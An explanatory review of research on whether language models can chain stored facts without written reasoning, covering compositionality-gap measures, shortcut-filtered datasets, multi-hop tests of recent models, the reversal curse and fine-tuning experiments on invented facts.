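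In other cases a model can give the right answer without chaining the facts. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's questions links the Toyota Alphard, a van, to its maker and then to the city where the maker has its headquarters. The city is also called Toyota, so a model can succeed by repeating the first word of the question. The Olympics question has a similar flaw. The United States hosted the Summer Games in the year Johansson was born. She was also born there, so a model that ignored the Olympics and named her country of birth would be marked right. Yang and colleagues excluded facts of this kind from their dataset, along with universities whose name reveals their country, such as the University of Washington.

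A question that combines two facts tests composition, in the sense used here, only if one lookup needs the result of another step. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. As a test, he proposed asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Greenblatt found that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 answered this correctly in all 128 attempts. But neither lookup needs the other's result, so the model can do both at the same time. Gao's harder question asks for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model needs this sum before it can look up the element. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80 per cent of the time at best, and Opus 4.5 failed every time.

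### The compositionality gap

The compositionality gap measures how often a model fails to combine facts that it can state separately. Suppose a model is tested on 200 two-hop questions. It answers both single-hop questions correctly for 120 of them, but gets only 72 of those 120 two-hop questions right. The gap is the 48 failures divided by 120, or 40 per cent, and conditional accuracy is 72/120, or 60 per cent. The two always add up to 100 per cent. Getting 10 of the other 80 two-hop questions right would raise the model's overall accuracy but not change the gap. Dividing the 48 failures by all 200 questions would give only 24 per cent, so the denominator a paper uses is worth checking.

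Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick, Press's team tested the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, and found that the models consistently failed to combine facts they could recall separately.

Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement on newer models, with ten demonstrations in each prompt and answers of a word or a number. Averaged over four tasks, the gap fell from 72 per cent for Llama 3 1B to 39 per cent for the instruction-tuned 405B model, which did no better than the 70B model. For OLMo 2 it fell from 74 per cent at 1B to 49 per cent at 32B. OpenAI's o4-mini, which could write out reasoning before it answered, had a gap of 18 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o. These averages cover more than recall of facts, because one of the four tasks was arithmetic and another was translating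 opposites. They also depend heavily on which tasks are included, since the gap for Llama 3 3B ranged from 20 to 100 per cent across all 18 tasks.

The gap understates failures to compose when a model uses shortcuts, because a lucky guess counts as a success. It also overstates them when the model's knowledge is unreliable. A model may answer a single-hop question correctly once but get it wrong when someone rephrases it, and its failure on the two-hop question then counts as a failure to compose.

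Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, tried to correct the second error. They counted a question only if the model answered each sub-question correctly and gave the right answer to several paraphrases of every fact the question required. The paraphrase test removed 15 to 44 per cent of the questions that the usual check would have admitted, but the failure rate fell by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Unstable knowledge therefore inflated the gap in these models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, but didn't account for most of it.

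They also compared models that passed the fact test about equally often. On questions needing two facts, Qwen3-8B failed none of 17, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 3 of 25 (12 per cent) and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19 (47 per cent). Models that know the facts equally well apparently aren't equally good at using them, although the samples are very small. The two-fact questions also asked which of two events came first. As with uranium and Euler, the model can recall each date independently, so the result concerns comparing facts rather than chaining them through a bridge entity.

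The gap between recalling two facts and combining them can be nearly total when a model has almost no chance of guessing the answer. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), the bridge entity was always one of 100,000 individuals, and a typical question was about the birthday of someone's friend. In most of the training set-ups, models almost never answered the combined question for a held-out group of people, even when they could name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

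### SOCRATES: questions without shortcuts

Yang and colleagues checked how many of the questions in Press and colleagues' dataset a model might answer by associating the first entity directly with the answer. They searched Dolma, a large public collection of training text, for documents that mention both, and found at least one for 85 per cent of the questions. The figure was 100 per cent for questions about the capital of a person's country.

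Their own dataset, SOCRATES, tries to rule out such associations. They began with facts from Wikidata that are well known separately but seldom mentioned together, such as a person's birth year and the winner of that year's Nobel Prize in Literature. This gave about 100,000 candidate questions. Companies rarely publish their training data, so the researchers assembled a substitute of about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections. They discarded every question whose first entity and answer occurred in the same document, under any of their known names. That left 7,232 questions, with a city, country, university or year as the bridge. They also extended the search to the whole web through Google, and strong results on certain types of question persisted.

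During testing they also removed questions that a model could guess, and answers in which it wrote out the bridge entity or listed several candidates. Their score, latent composability, is conditional accuracy on the remaining cases. When they compared models, they used only questions for which all the models knew both hops. Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis's comparison lacked this safeguard.

Of the 41 models tested, the best were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averaged 8.4 per cent, and GPT-4o, which averaged 7.6 per cent. Their scores depended heavily on the type of bridge. When it was a country, as in going from a university to the national anthem of its country, Claude scored 82.6 per cent and GPT-4o 84.5 per cent. When it was a year, as in going from a person to the Nobel laureate of their birth year, they scored 6.7 and 5.7 per cent.

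The overall score is low mainly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge, and only 166 have a country. The same models would have looked very good at latent reasoning on a dataset with the opposite mix, so a single figure for "two-hop accuracy" means little without the mix of question types.

Yang and colleagues suggest that models do better with countries because facts about countries more often appear together, or already combined, in pretraining data. Partial guessing may also contribute. Of the 166 country questions, 138 begin with a university, and even when its name doesn't state the country, the language of the name can hint at it. The guess test deletes the name and so removes this hint, which means it can't show whether the model used it. A model that did would still have to get from the country to the anthem, but it would have inferred the bridge entity without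 recalling a fact about the university. A person's name is a much weaker clue to their exact year of birth.

To see how much the filters mattered, the researchers built a second dataset with nearly the same mix of relations but no filters. Scores on it were about three times as high. Most of the apparent ability on unfiltered questions may therefore come from shortcuts, though the filtered questions are probably also about more obscure entities.

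The strongest evidence that models do compose some answers comes from OLMo 7B. Its developers have published its training text in order, so the researchers could verify that the first entity and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. In 110 cases, the model knew both single hops at some point in its training and didn't seem to be guessing. It answered the two-hop question correctly in 13 of them, and in 12 of the 13 it had learned the single hops first. So even a small model combined facts it had learned separately, though only rarely.

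### Longer chains in newer models

Greenblatt's test, from around January 2026, shows how much these results have changed. He built questions from facts that models learn in pretraining, usually with a number as the bridge. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Few people would write about technetium and the prizewinner together, and always giving the most common answer would score less than 5 per cent. The models had to answer immediately. To check the questions, he confirmed that Opus 4.5 got 99.7 per cent of the single hops right, and 96.8 per cent of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

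| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, plain prompt | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, plain prompt | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network extra positions to compute in before it must respond. They don't let it return to an earlier layer, so it is unclear why they help with a task whose steps must come in order. Repeating the question several times worked about as well.

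GPT-4's 3.9 per cent on three hops is no better than guessing might achieve, but Gemini's 34 per cent is clearly better. No model did much better than chance on four hops. The closest match in SOCRATES is the set of questions with a year as the bridge, on which GPT-4o scored 5.7 per cent. The two datasets aren't directly comparable, but Gemini 3 Pro could more often than not follow the kind of chain on which the best models of 2024 failed. Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5, however, so progress wasn't steady across releases.

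Greenblatt did not search training text for co-occurring entities, and some of his questions would probably fail the SOCRATES filter. One asks for the motto of the 35th state to join the United States, and an encyclopaedia article on that state is likely to give both its number and its motto. Such co-occurrence can't explain the success on questions that link an atomic number to a Nobel Prize.

A more serious doubt is whether Gemini 3 Pro was answering without reasoning. Google offers no way to turn its reasoning off, so Greenblatt supplied the beginning of the model's reply through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and marked any response that came back with visible reasoning as wrong. OpenRouter could have failed to return some of the reasoning. He put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10 per cent. The near-chance result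 on four hops supports his estimate, since a model that was writing out hidden steps should have managed those as well. He also limited responses to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for hidden steps, and much higher limits barely changed the scores.

Later in 2026, Rohan Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts he wrote. He ran each prompt at least 20 times, for 540 samples per model, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of them. Astra never did worse than Sol. He estimates that Astra can manage roughly four or five hops, even when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three.

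The prompts in one group differ in how they identify a capital. In each, the model must then find the inventor the capital's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number.

| How the prompt identifies the capital | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
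| As the last capital down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Accuracy falls as the description gets longer, as one would expect if Astra works through the extra hops and sometimes makes mistakes. But a model could skip some of the hops. Only one of the four capitals on the Danube has an airport named after an inventor, so a model could identify it without working out which capital is farthest downstream. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that knew only that the answer was the length of a surname could guess correctly about one time in seven. Astra's 20 per cent on the longest version (four correct answers out of 20) is therefore weak evidence that it works through the hops. Its scores of 62 and 70 per cent are much harder to explain by guessing.

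Subramani describes the study as unsystematic. Running a prompt 50 times gives a good estimate of the model's accuracy on that prompt but doesn't show how accurate it is on other questions, so the 540 samples amount to 24 data points. The difference between the two models is large enough to take seriously, but the number of hops is a rough estimate.

Astra's design may explain part of the difference. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reported that part of the model is a looped transformer, the design that Ouro-1.4B uses. In the "Imagine" example, a second pass through the same layers could look up Lennon's wife after the first pass identified Lennon. Subramani leans towards this kind of explanation.

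OpenAI's statements give looping a smaller role. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* The post's guess is that this means three or four loops. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) credits better pretraining for models' growing ability to do without written reasoning, and does not discuss the architecture. Comparing Astra with Sol can't separate the effect of looping from that of better pretraining, because the models presumably differ in both training and design. Running Astra with fewer loops would be a better test.

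### Time horizons without a chain of thought

A broader measure asks how long a task a model can complete with no written reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a study by Redwood Research and other groups, tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks, from mathematics and coding to factual recall. For each task they measured or estimated the time t that a person would need. They then fitted a curve to each model's probability of success,

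p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a ln t + b)),

where a and b are fitted numbers and a is negative, because longer tasks are harder. The 50 per cent time horizon is the value of t at which p(t) = ½, or e^(−b/a).

For GPT-5.5 the horizon was about three minutes. It had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If that trend continued, it would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their questions involve some factual recall. A model can instantly recall a fact that a person would need minutes to work out, so the horizon reflects memory as well as reasoning.

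Astra appears to have passed the 2028 forecast in 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using math tasks alone.

The estimate of about 19 minutes depends on an unusual assumption, that Astra would score zero on ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours. The researchers added these because Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the real benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show where its success falls to half. Without the imaginary benchmarks, the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. A commenter objected that the data gave no reason to expect zero on tasks of a few hours, and would conclude only that the horizon is probably above eight minutes, which seems the safer reading.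 When the researchers left out the benchmarks that no longer distinguish easy questions from hard ones, they got 9.2 minutes, which they consider probably too low.

A time horizon also does not translate into a number of hops. Subramani estimates that a person who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer most of the questions that Astra sometimes fails, far less than Astra's estimated horizon. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a perfect score for Astra on a benchmark called n-hop lookup, which has chains of up to ten hops and on which GPT-5.5 scored 63 per cent. Since Astra sometimes fails on much shorter chains of rare facts, the benchmark probably tests how well a model follows links, not whether it can recall them.

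## Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

A model that fails on a long chain of rare facts may be bad at chaining facts, or it may chain them well but only when the prompt states them. Researchers can tell these cases apart by keeping the task the same and changing only whether the facts are in the prompt or in the weights.

### The same chains from the prompt and from memory

In October 2026 Detkov and colleagues made this comparison on chains of one to six hops. They built the chains by random walks through Wikidata, moving between popular entities along single-valued relations, and kept 200 of each length. To limit shortcuts, they discarded any chain in which two non-neighbouring entities had a direct link in Wikidata or an entity's name revealed a later entity.

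For the memory condition, they asked the model about each fact separately and dropped the chain if the model missed one. For the prompt condition, they used invented names, so the model couldn't rely on memory, and included the 16 decoy chains, which had the same relations as the real one. A model that picked the end of one of the 17 chains at random would be right about 6 per cent of the time.

The main results are for three open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with reasoning switched off. All three answered every two-hop question correctly with the facts in the prompt, but only 37 to 64 per cent from memory. Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop scores in Greenblatt's test cover roughly the same range. On questions with four or more hops, none of the three got more than 12 per cent right from memory.

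Missing knowledge can't explain much of this gap, because the models had just answered every single-hop question correctly. Some of those answers may have been unstable, but failure rates fell by less than ten percentage points when Yu and colleagues used paraphrases to screen out unstable knowledge. Keeping only chains of facts that the model knows also favours the memory condition.

Accuracy also fell as chains got longer when the facts were in the prompt. Kimi, the best of the three, answered 99 per cent of three-hop questions, 81 per cent at four hops, 58 per cent at five and 29 per cent at six. DeepSeek was no better than chance by five hops, and Nemotron by six. The proportion by which Kimi's accuracy fell grew with each extra hop, from about 18 per cent between three and four hops to half between five and six. Accuracy fell more steeply when the models had to recall the facts from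 memory. The model that scored 64 per cent at two hops would have scored 0.64³, or 26 per cent, at four if it had lost the same proportion at each further hop, but it scored 12 per cent at most. Later hops therefore seem harder than earlier ones, as one would expect if the network runs out of layers for them.

In another condition, the prompt stated the facts under their real names, among 16 real decoy chains, so the models could use both the prompt and their memory. At six hops they scored 36 to 71 per cent, compared with 4 to 29 per cent from the prompt alone and 2 to 6 per cent from memory alone. If the models had made two independent attempts, one from the prompt and one from memory, even the best score in each condition would give a combined success rate of only 1 − (1 − 0.29)(1 − 0.06), or 33 per cent.

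One explanation is that stored facts help the model follow the chain of facts in the prompt. Another is that real names restore a shortcut that the invented names had blocked. A chain that begins with an American film is unlikely to end with a medieval French duke, so a model could reject many decoys without following any chain. Decoys matched to the answer by country and period would help distinguish these explanations.

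Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, found a similar advantage for real names in longer texts. They wrote two versions of the same document collection from 161,000 Wikidata facts, one with real names and one with invented names of the same kind, so that a city named after a person was still named after that person. They then compared a model's performance on the two. Retrieving relevant documents improved its answers in both versions, but the model still did better with real names.

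A model's stored facts help only if they agree with the prompt. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) gave models correct facts that contradicted what they had stored. The supplied facts improved performance surprisingly little, and sometimes the models did worse with them than without them. Performance also fell as the number of conflicting facts rose.

### Chains and branching graphs

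Detkov and colleagues' other test seems to contradict their result on chains. Each prompt listed the links of a random graph with 50 to 60 nodes and asked the model to name a node exactly k hops from a start node a. The right answers are the nodes in the set

S_k(a) = {u : dist(a, u) = k},

where dist(a, u) is the length of the shortest path between a and u. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a direct neighbour 99 to 100 per cent of the time, but a node two hops away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. Twelve other models, with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern. Since nodes have three links on average, about one node in seven lies exactly two hops from the start, so the lowest of these scores is no better than naming a node at random.

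In a Wikidata chain, the question names the relation to follow at each step, and only one fact fits. In the random graph, links have no labels and run in both directions. The model has to choose one of about three neighbours, then follow a link from it to a node that is neither the start nor directly linked to the start.

Excluding shorter routes probably accounts for only part of the difficulty. By a rough calculation, a model that followed two links at random would return to the start about a third of the time, and would land on one of the start's neighbours in only about 6 per cent of the other cases. It would score over 60 per cent, well above any of the three models. Branching may be the bigger obstacle. When three neighbours match, an attention step might retrieve a blend of all three, which would be a poor basis for the next lookup. This is speculative, but one could test it by labelling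 each link and naming the labels in the question.

The other versions of the task were even harder. No model got more than 12 per cent of the sets right when asked to list every node two hops away, or more than 16 per cent of the counts right when asked how many there were. The main models were right 49 to 56 per cent of the time when asked whether a given node was exactly three hops away, which is close to chance.

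Greenblatt's lookup-table test resembles the Wikidata chains more closely. For each hop, he gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table of all possible values, such as each year's winner of the physics Nobel Prize. With the question and the tables repeated in the prompt, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75 per cent of the four-hop ones. Without tables, four-hop scores were close to chance. He points out that the tables turn the task into exact string matching. Each entry has a single value, so the model never has to choose between branches.

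### Small models and rival chains

A small model can fail to follow even a single-valued chain in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens each. The two-hop prompt gave the birth years of three people, linked three more people to them by birth year (Bob to Ann, for example), and ended with "Bob was born in the year of". Picking one of the three years at random would score 33.3 per cent.

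The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50 per cent, and every other model stayed within five points of chance. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the larger transformers' advantage. The same models were right at least 99 per cent of the time when a short prompt stated the year directly, so their difficulty was in combining the facts.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found a similar failure in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. These were base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. They answered correctly when the prompt contained one two-hop chain, but when it also contained a second, irrelevant chain, they guessed between the endings of the two chains.

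Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on artificial chains, and it went through a similar stage. It first learned to tell endings from bridge entities and chose an ending at random. After about 800 training steps, it abruptly learned to follow the right chain. A model at the guessing stage would get a perfect score on prompts that contain only one chain. This is another reason to be cautious about the 88.6 per cent that Llama 3.1 8B scored when Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis gave it only the two facts it needed.

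The models that answered every two-hop question in Detkov and colleagues' test were assistant models, and the largest have far more than 8 billion parameters. Either difference could explain their success. Guo and colleagues found that their base models learned to ignore the irrelevant chain after very few steps of fine-tuning, which suggests that size isn't the only factor. This finding also seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu's view that skills missing after pretraining are hard to add later. Perhaps Guo and colleagues' models were already close to having the skill before fine-tuning. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, had seen about 15 times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models.

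### The same documents as a prompt or as training data

The facts in a model's weights usually come from pretraining, where no one can control how often or in what form the model sees them. Fine-tuning on invented facts gives the experimenter that control. Balesni and colleagues found that models are much worse at combining facts learned separately through fine-tuning than at combining facts from pretraining.

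In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on sets of invented documents with putting the same documents in its prompt. They scored each possible answer by the probability the model gave it, so the model wrote out no reasoning.

Their richest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in about 2,200 short articles. The facts mirrored real ones, but nonsense words replaced all the nouns, verbs and adjectives. If "gruds" are dogs, "abmes" are mammals and "rony" means warm-blooded, the tests looked like this:

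| Test | What the documents state | What the model must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Gruds are a type of abmes | Abmes include gruds |
| Syllogism | Gruds are abmes; abmes are rony | Gruds are rony |
| Category holdout | One fact about a category, its parent category | Everything else that follows from that fact |

The syllogism is a two-hop chain with "abmes" as the bridge entity. Prompting did better than fine-tuning on reversals and syllogisms. The difference was larger in a simpler dataset of 69 separate syllogisms, where the fine-tuned model was above chance but well behind the prompted one. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helped mainly with syllogisms that a model can solve by loose association, since a model that has seen "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may produce "All X include Z" without any logic.

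Prompting hardly helped on the category holdouts. These are harder because the documents offer so few clues about the category, but the way the researchers built the prompts may also have contributed to the poor result. For their largest datasets, they put only a randomly chosen eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer prompts made the model confuse facts. A category with only one stated fact is the most likely to have none left in the prompt. If that happened here, the test understates how well the model can use facts in its prompt.

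The advantage of prompting also depended on the model and the words used. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning beat prompting on some tests, including syllogisms. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the names of fictional celebrities with nonsense, the larger model became much worse at using the facts in its prompt. Like Gu and colleagues' result, this suggests that experiments with strange names underestimate how well a model can use supplied facts.

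They also ran a preliminary test in which the prompt or the training data supplied a procedure instead of facts. The model had to work out a made-up set of rules, resembling differentiation, from examples. Prompting did better with only a few examples, but its score barely changed as the number of examples grew, while fine-tuning kept improving. So the case for prompting is weaker when the model needs a procedure and plenty of examples are available.

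### The reversal curse

Lampinen and colleagues found the widest gap between prompting and fine-tuning on a dataset from Berglund and colleagues. A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" can complete that sentence but can't name her when asked who directed the film, a failure that Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse. With the whole dataset in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash almost always chose the right name from four options. After fine-tuning, it almost never did, although guessing would score 25 per cent. The tuned model chose names it had learned to produce during training, and the right name was never among them.

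*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the two directions more carefully than the usual shorthand of "A is B" and "B is A". A model is trained on a fact A R B, then asked for A given B and the inverse relation R⁻¹. The relation has to be inverted because swapping only the names can produce a sentence that doesn't follow from the original. Some inverse questions also have more than one correct answer. David Shire wrote many pieces of music, so a model asked what he composed can answer correctly without naming "It Goes Like It Goes".

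The reversal curse arises because next-word training rewards the model only for predicting what comes next. If A always comes before B, the weights learn to produce B from A but not A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified transformer, in which one block of the weight matrix holds the forward associations and another would have to hold the reverse ones. Training on forward facts alone leaves the reverse block at zero, so the right answer to a reversed question scores no higher than a wrong one. Facts in a prompt don't have this problem, because both names are present when the question arrives and attention can start from either.

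Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation with training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and make the model restore them. On held-out celebrities whose facts the models had seen only in the forward direction, these methods raised reversal accuracy from near zero to 45 per cent for one model and 86 per cent for another. When the researchers never hid the name at the start of the fact, accuracy fell to zero for both models, which shows that the models had to practise producing the name that answers the reversed question.

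Even the successful models don't seem to store one fact that works in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal states for a fact and its reverse and found them far apart, with no simple transformation from one to the other. In the model that gained less, the step from a fact to its reverse looked no different from the step to an unrelated fact. The probe could detect only linear relationships, so a nonlinear link is possible, but the results fit a model that stores each direction separately.

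Reversal matters for chains because a path has a direction. A model fine-tuned only on "David Shire composed 'It Goes Like It Goes'" has learned to go from the composer to the song, but a question about the spouse of the song's composer requires going from the song to the composer. The model may fail this two-hop question because it can't make the first hop, even if it is good at chaining. An experimenter can detect this only by asking the single-hop questions in the same direction as the path, as Detkov and colleagues did.

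Fine-tuned models can sometimes reach a reversed fact by another route. On the dataset of nonsense categories, models that were only fine-tuned had some above-chance accuracy on reversals, probably because other facts supported the same conclusion. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) therefore tested reversals without such support separately. They also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to write out its reasoning. Given the description of a free-diver, the trained model went through celebrities one by one, recalling what each was known for and looking for a match. This strategy needs only forward lookups, but the model's accuracy on a single attempt stayed low and well below that of a model with the dataset in its prompt.

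### Training on inferences drawn in context

Models draw more inferences from documents in a prompt than from documents in their training data, so Lampinen and colleagues used prompting to improve the training data. They asked a language model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the whole training set with one document, and asked for everything that followed from that document in light of the rest. They then fine-tuned on both the original documents and the new inferences.

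This closed most of the gap between the fine-tuned model and the prompted one. The fine-tuned model became nearly as accurate on the celebrities and often did better on the nonsense categories. Most of the extra work happens before the model is used, since later prompts don't need to contain the documents.

It is less clear what the model gains from this. If the new training data includes "Gruds are rony", the model can answer the question by recalling that conclusion instead of combining two facts. This is a shortcut in the sense used earlier, even though another model reached the conclusion by sound reasoning.

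Chaudhry and colleagues provide good evidence that this is mostly what happens. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on two collections of nonsense facts with similar structures but different names, and added inferences for only one of them. The added inferences helped the model with that collection, but it did no better on the other than a model trained without added inferences. If the extra data had taught a general way of combining stored facts, some of the benefit should have carried over.

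Storing conclusions also becomes less practical as the number of facts grows. Suppose a graph has 1,000 entities, each with 30 single-valued relations that always lead to other entities in the graph. It contains 30,000 facts but 900,000 two-hop paths (1,000 × 30 × 30), and each further hop multiplies the number of paths by 30. Writing out all the inferences is practical for a small set of documents or for predictable questions, but not for all the facts in a model's weights.

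### Fine-tuning against retrieval

One result seems to favour the weights over the prompt. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, fine-tuning on questions and answers beat retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. These are the scores on multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, where guessing would give 25 per cent:

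| Model | Untuned | Retrieved passages in prompt | Fine-tuned on plain text | Fine-tuned on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

Fine-tuning on plain text, the condition closest to Lampinen and colleagues' basic fine-tuning, raised accuracy by only four to seven points, while retrieval raised it by about 40. So in this study too, models given only a set of documents used them much better in the prompt than in the weights.

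Fine-tuning on questions gave the model far more than the documents did. The researchers cut the event descriptions into 200-token passages and had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 write questions about each one. They trained on DeepSeek's questions and tested on GPT-4's, so a training question and a test question could ask about the same facts from the same passage, or even the same combination of facts. The model would then only need to remember an answer, much as it does after training on inferences drawn in context.

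The fine-tuned models also practised the test format. They had an added output layer trained to choose among the options. The models with retrieved passages had only three examples in the prompt. Language models may write wrong options that are easy to recognise, and thousands of training questions would teach a model to spot them. The researchers could measure this effect by training a model on the answer options without the questions.

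Retrieval also has a weakness, because the search system must find the right passages. This one kept the best four of 20 candidates, so some prompts probably lacked a fact that the question needed. A closer comparison would put every necessary fact in the prompt, as Detkov and colleagues did. It would also test the fine-tuned models on events that none of their training questions covered, and give the prompted models the same practice with multiple-choice questions.

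## Why facts learned separately in fine-tuning often fail to combine

A fine-tuned model can answer a two-hop question by recalling a similar question from its training, as may have happened with the events of 2024. Balesni and colleagues prevented this by inventing all the facts and keeping the test questions out of the training data. Their models could state two newly learned facts but could not combine them without writing out the steps. Facts did combine in a few other conditions, which helps narrow down the cause of the failure.

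### Two invented facts

Each of the 693 fictional chains links a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. For example, Russ's spouse is Hay, who was born in Showing. The two single-hop questions for each chain were in separate documents. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, once with a direct answer and once with the steps written out. The other 243 chains had only the single-hop questions. With 30 wordings of each question and answer, there were (450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

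The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this material and tested them on two-hop questions about the other 243 chains. All four learned the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Accuracy could hide partial success. A model that had learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing might give "Showing" a little more probability than other cities without ranking it first. The researchers therefore also measured the loss for Llama and Qwen, which is −ln p when the model gives the right answer probability p. Throughout training, this loss stayed almost equal to the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions, so the models gave the right city no more probability than any other.

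The models failed despite a lot of help with the procedure. The training data included 13,500 direct answers to two-hop questions, every test prompt contained another 20 worked examples, and Llama and Qwen could choose only among cities that were answers in the test. Llama also scored at chance when trained on the single facts alone, so the 450 solved chains had not helped it answer new chains directly. The solved chains did teach it to write out the steps, which it did much worse when trained without them.

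### Two failed repairs

The order of the layers, as in the "Imagine" example, may be one cause, but it can't be the only one. If each fact were stored at a random depth, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50 per cent.

Balesni and colleagues tested this by training Llama in stages. They let only layers 0 to 12 change while it learned the first facts, and only layers 12 to 24 while it learned the second. They then trained all layers on two-hop questions and repeated the cycle. The loss on new two-hop questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at single facts and at written-out reasoning, which could also explain part of the poor two-hop result.

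Their other repair rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity. They added a term to the usual language-modelling loss:

L = L_LM + c · L_aux.

The extra term applied to the hidden state in layer 10 at the end of the phrase describing the bridge, such as "Russ's spouse". In one version, the term was low if the network's output layer would turn this state into "Hay". In the other, it was low if the state resembled the input embedding of "Hay", the vector the network starts from when it reads the name.

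The extra term fell to zero on the training questions but stayed high on the test questions. The model had memorised which bridge to represent for each training chain but hadn't learned to find the bridge in a new one. Because it never represented the bridge well on the test questions, this repair can't show whether a model would use a well-represented bridge. Balesni and colleagues also point out that the term rewarded the model only for finding the bridge, not for using it in another lookup.

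### Conditions in which facts combine

Llama did better than chance when each training document contained both facts of a chain. Extra sentences about the couple's height and hobbies made little difference. Accuracy fell when sentences about three other couples separated the two facts. With ten, accuracy was back at chance, although the loss was still better than chance.

This result is weaker evidence of composition than it seems. A document that mentions Russ and later Showing trains the model to expect "Showing" after "Russ", so the model could answer correctly without combining the two facts. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation. It would also explain why including other couples hurts performance, since their names and cities make the association between Russ and Showing less distinct.

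A Llama model without fine-tuning also beat chance when the prompt stated both facts alongside the facts from ten other chains. Attention can then reach both facts directly, without any lookup in the weights. This result is consistent with *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, in which prompting outperformed fine-tuning on syllogisms.

The most important exception is the mixed case, in which the model learns an invented first fact and already knows the second from pretraining. For example, the model learned that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to say who created her favourite language (Martin Odersky). The researchers made 17 small datasets of this kind, each with about 20 new facts, and trained on no two-hop questions. Llama recalled more than 99 per cent of the new facts. It correctly answered about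 65 per cent of the questions about the real entities and about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions without writing out any steps.

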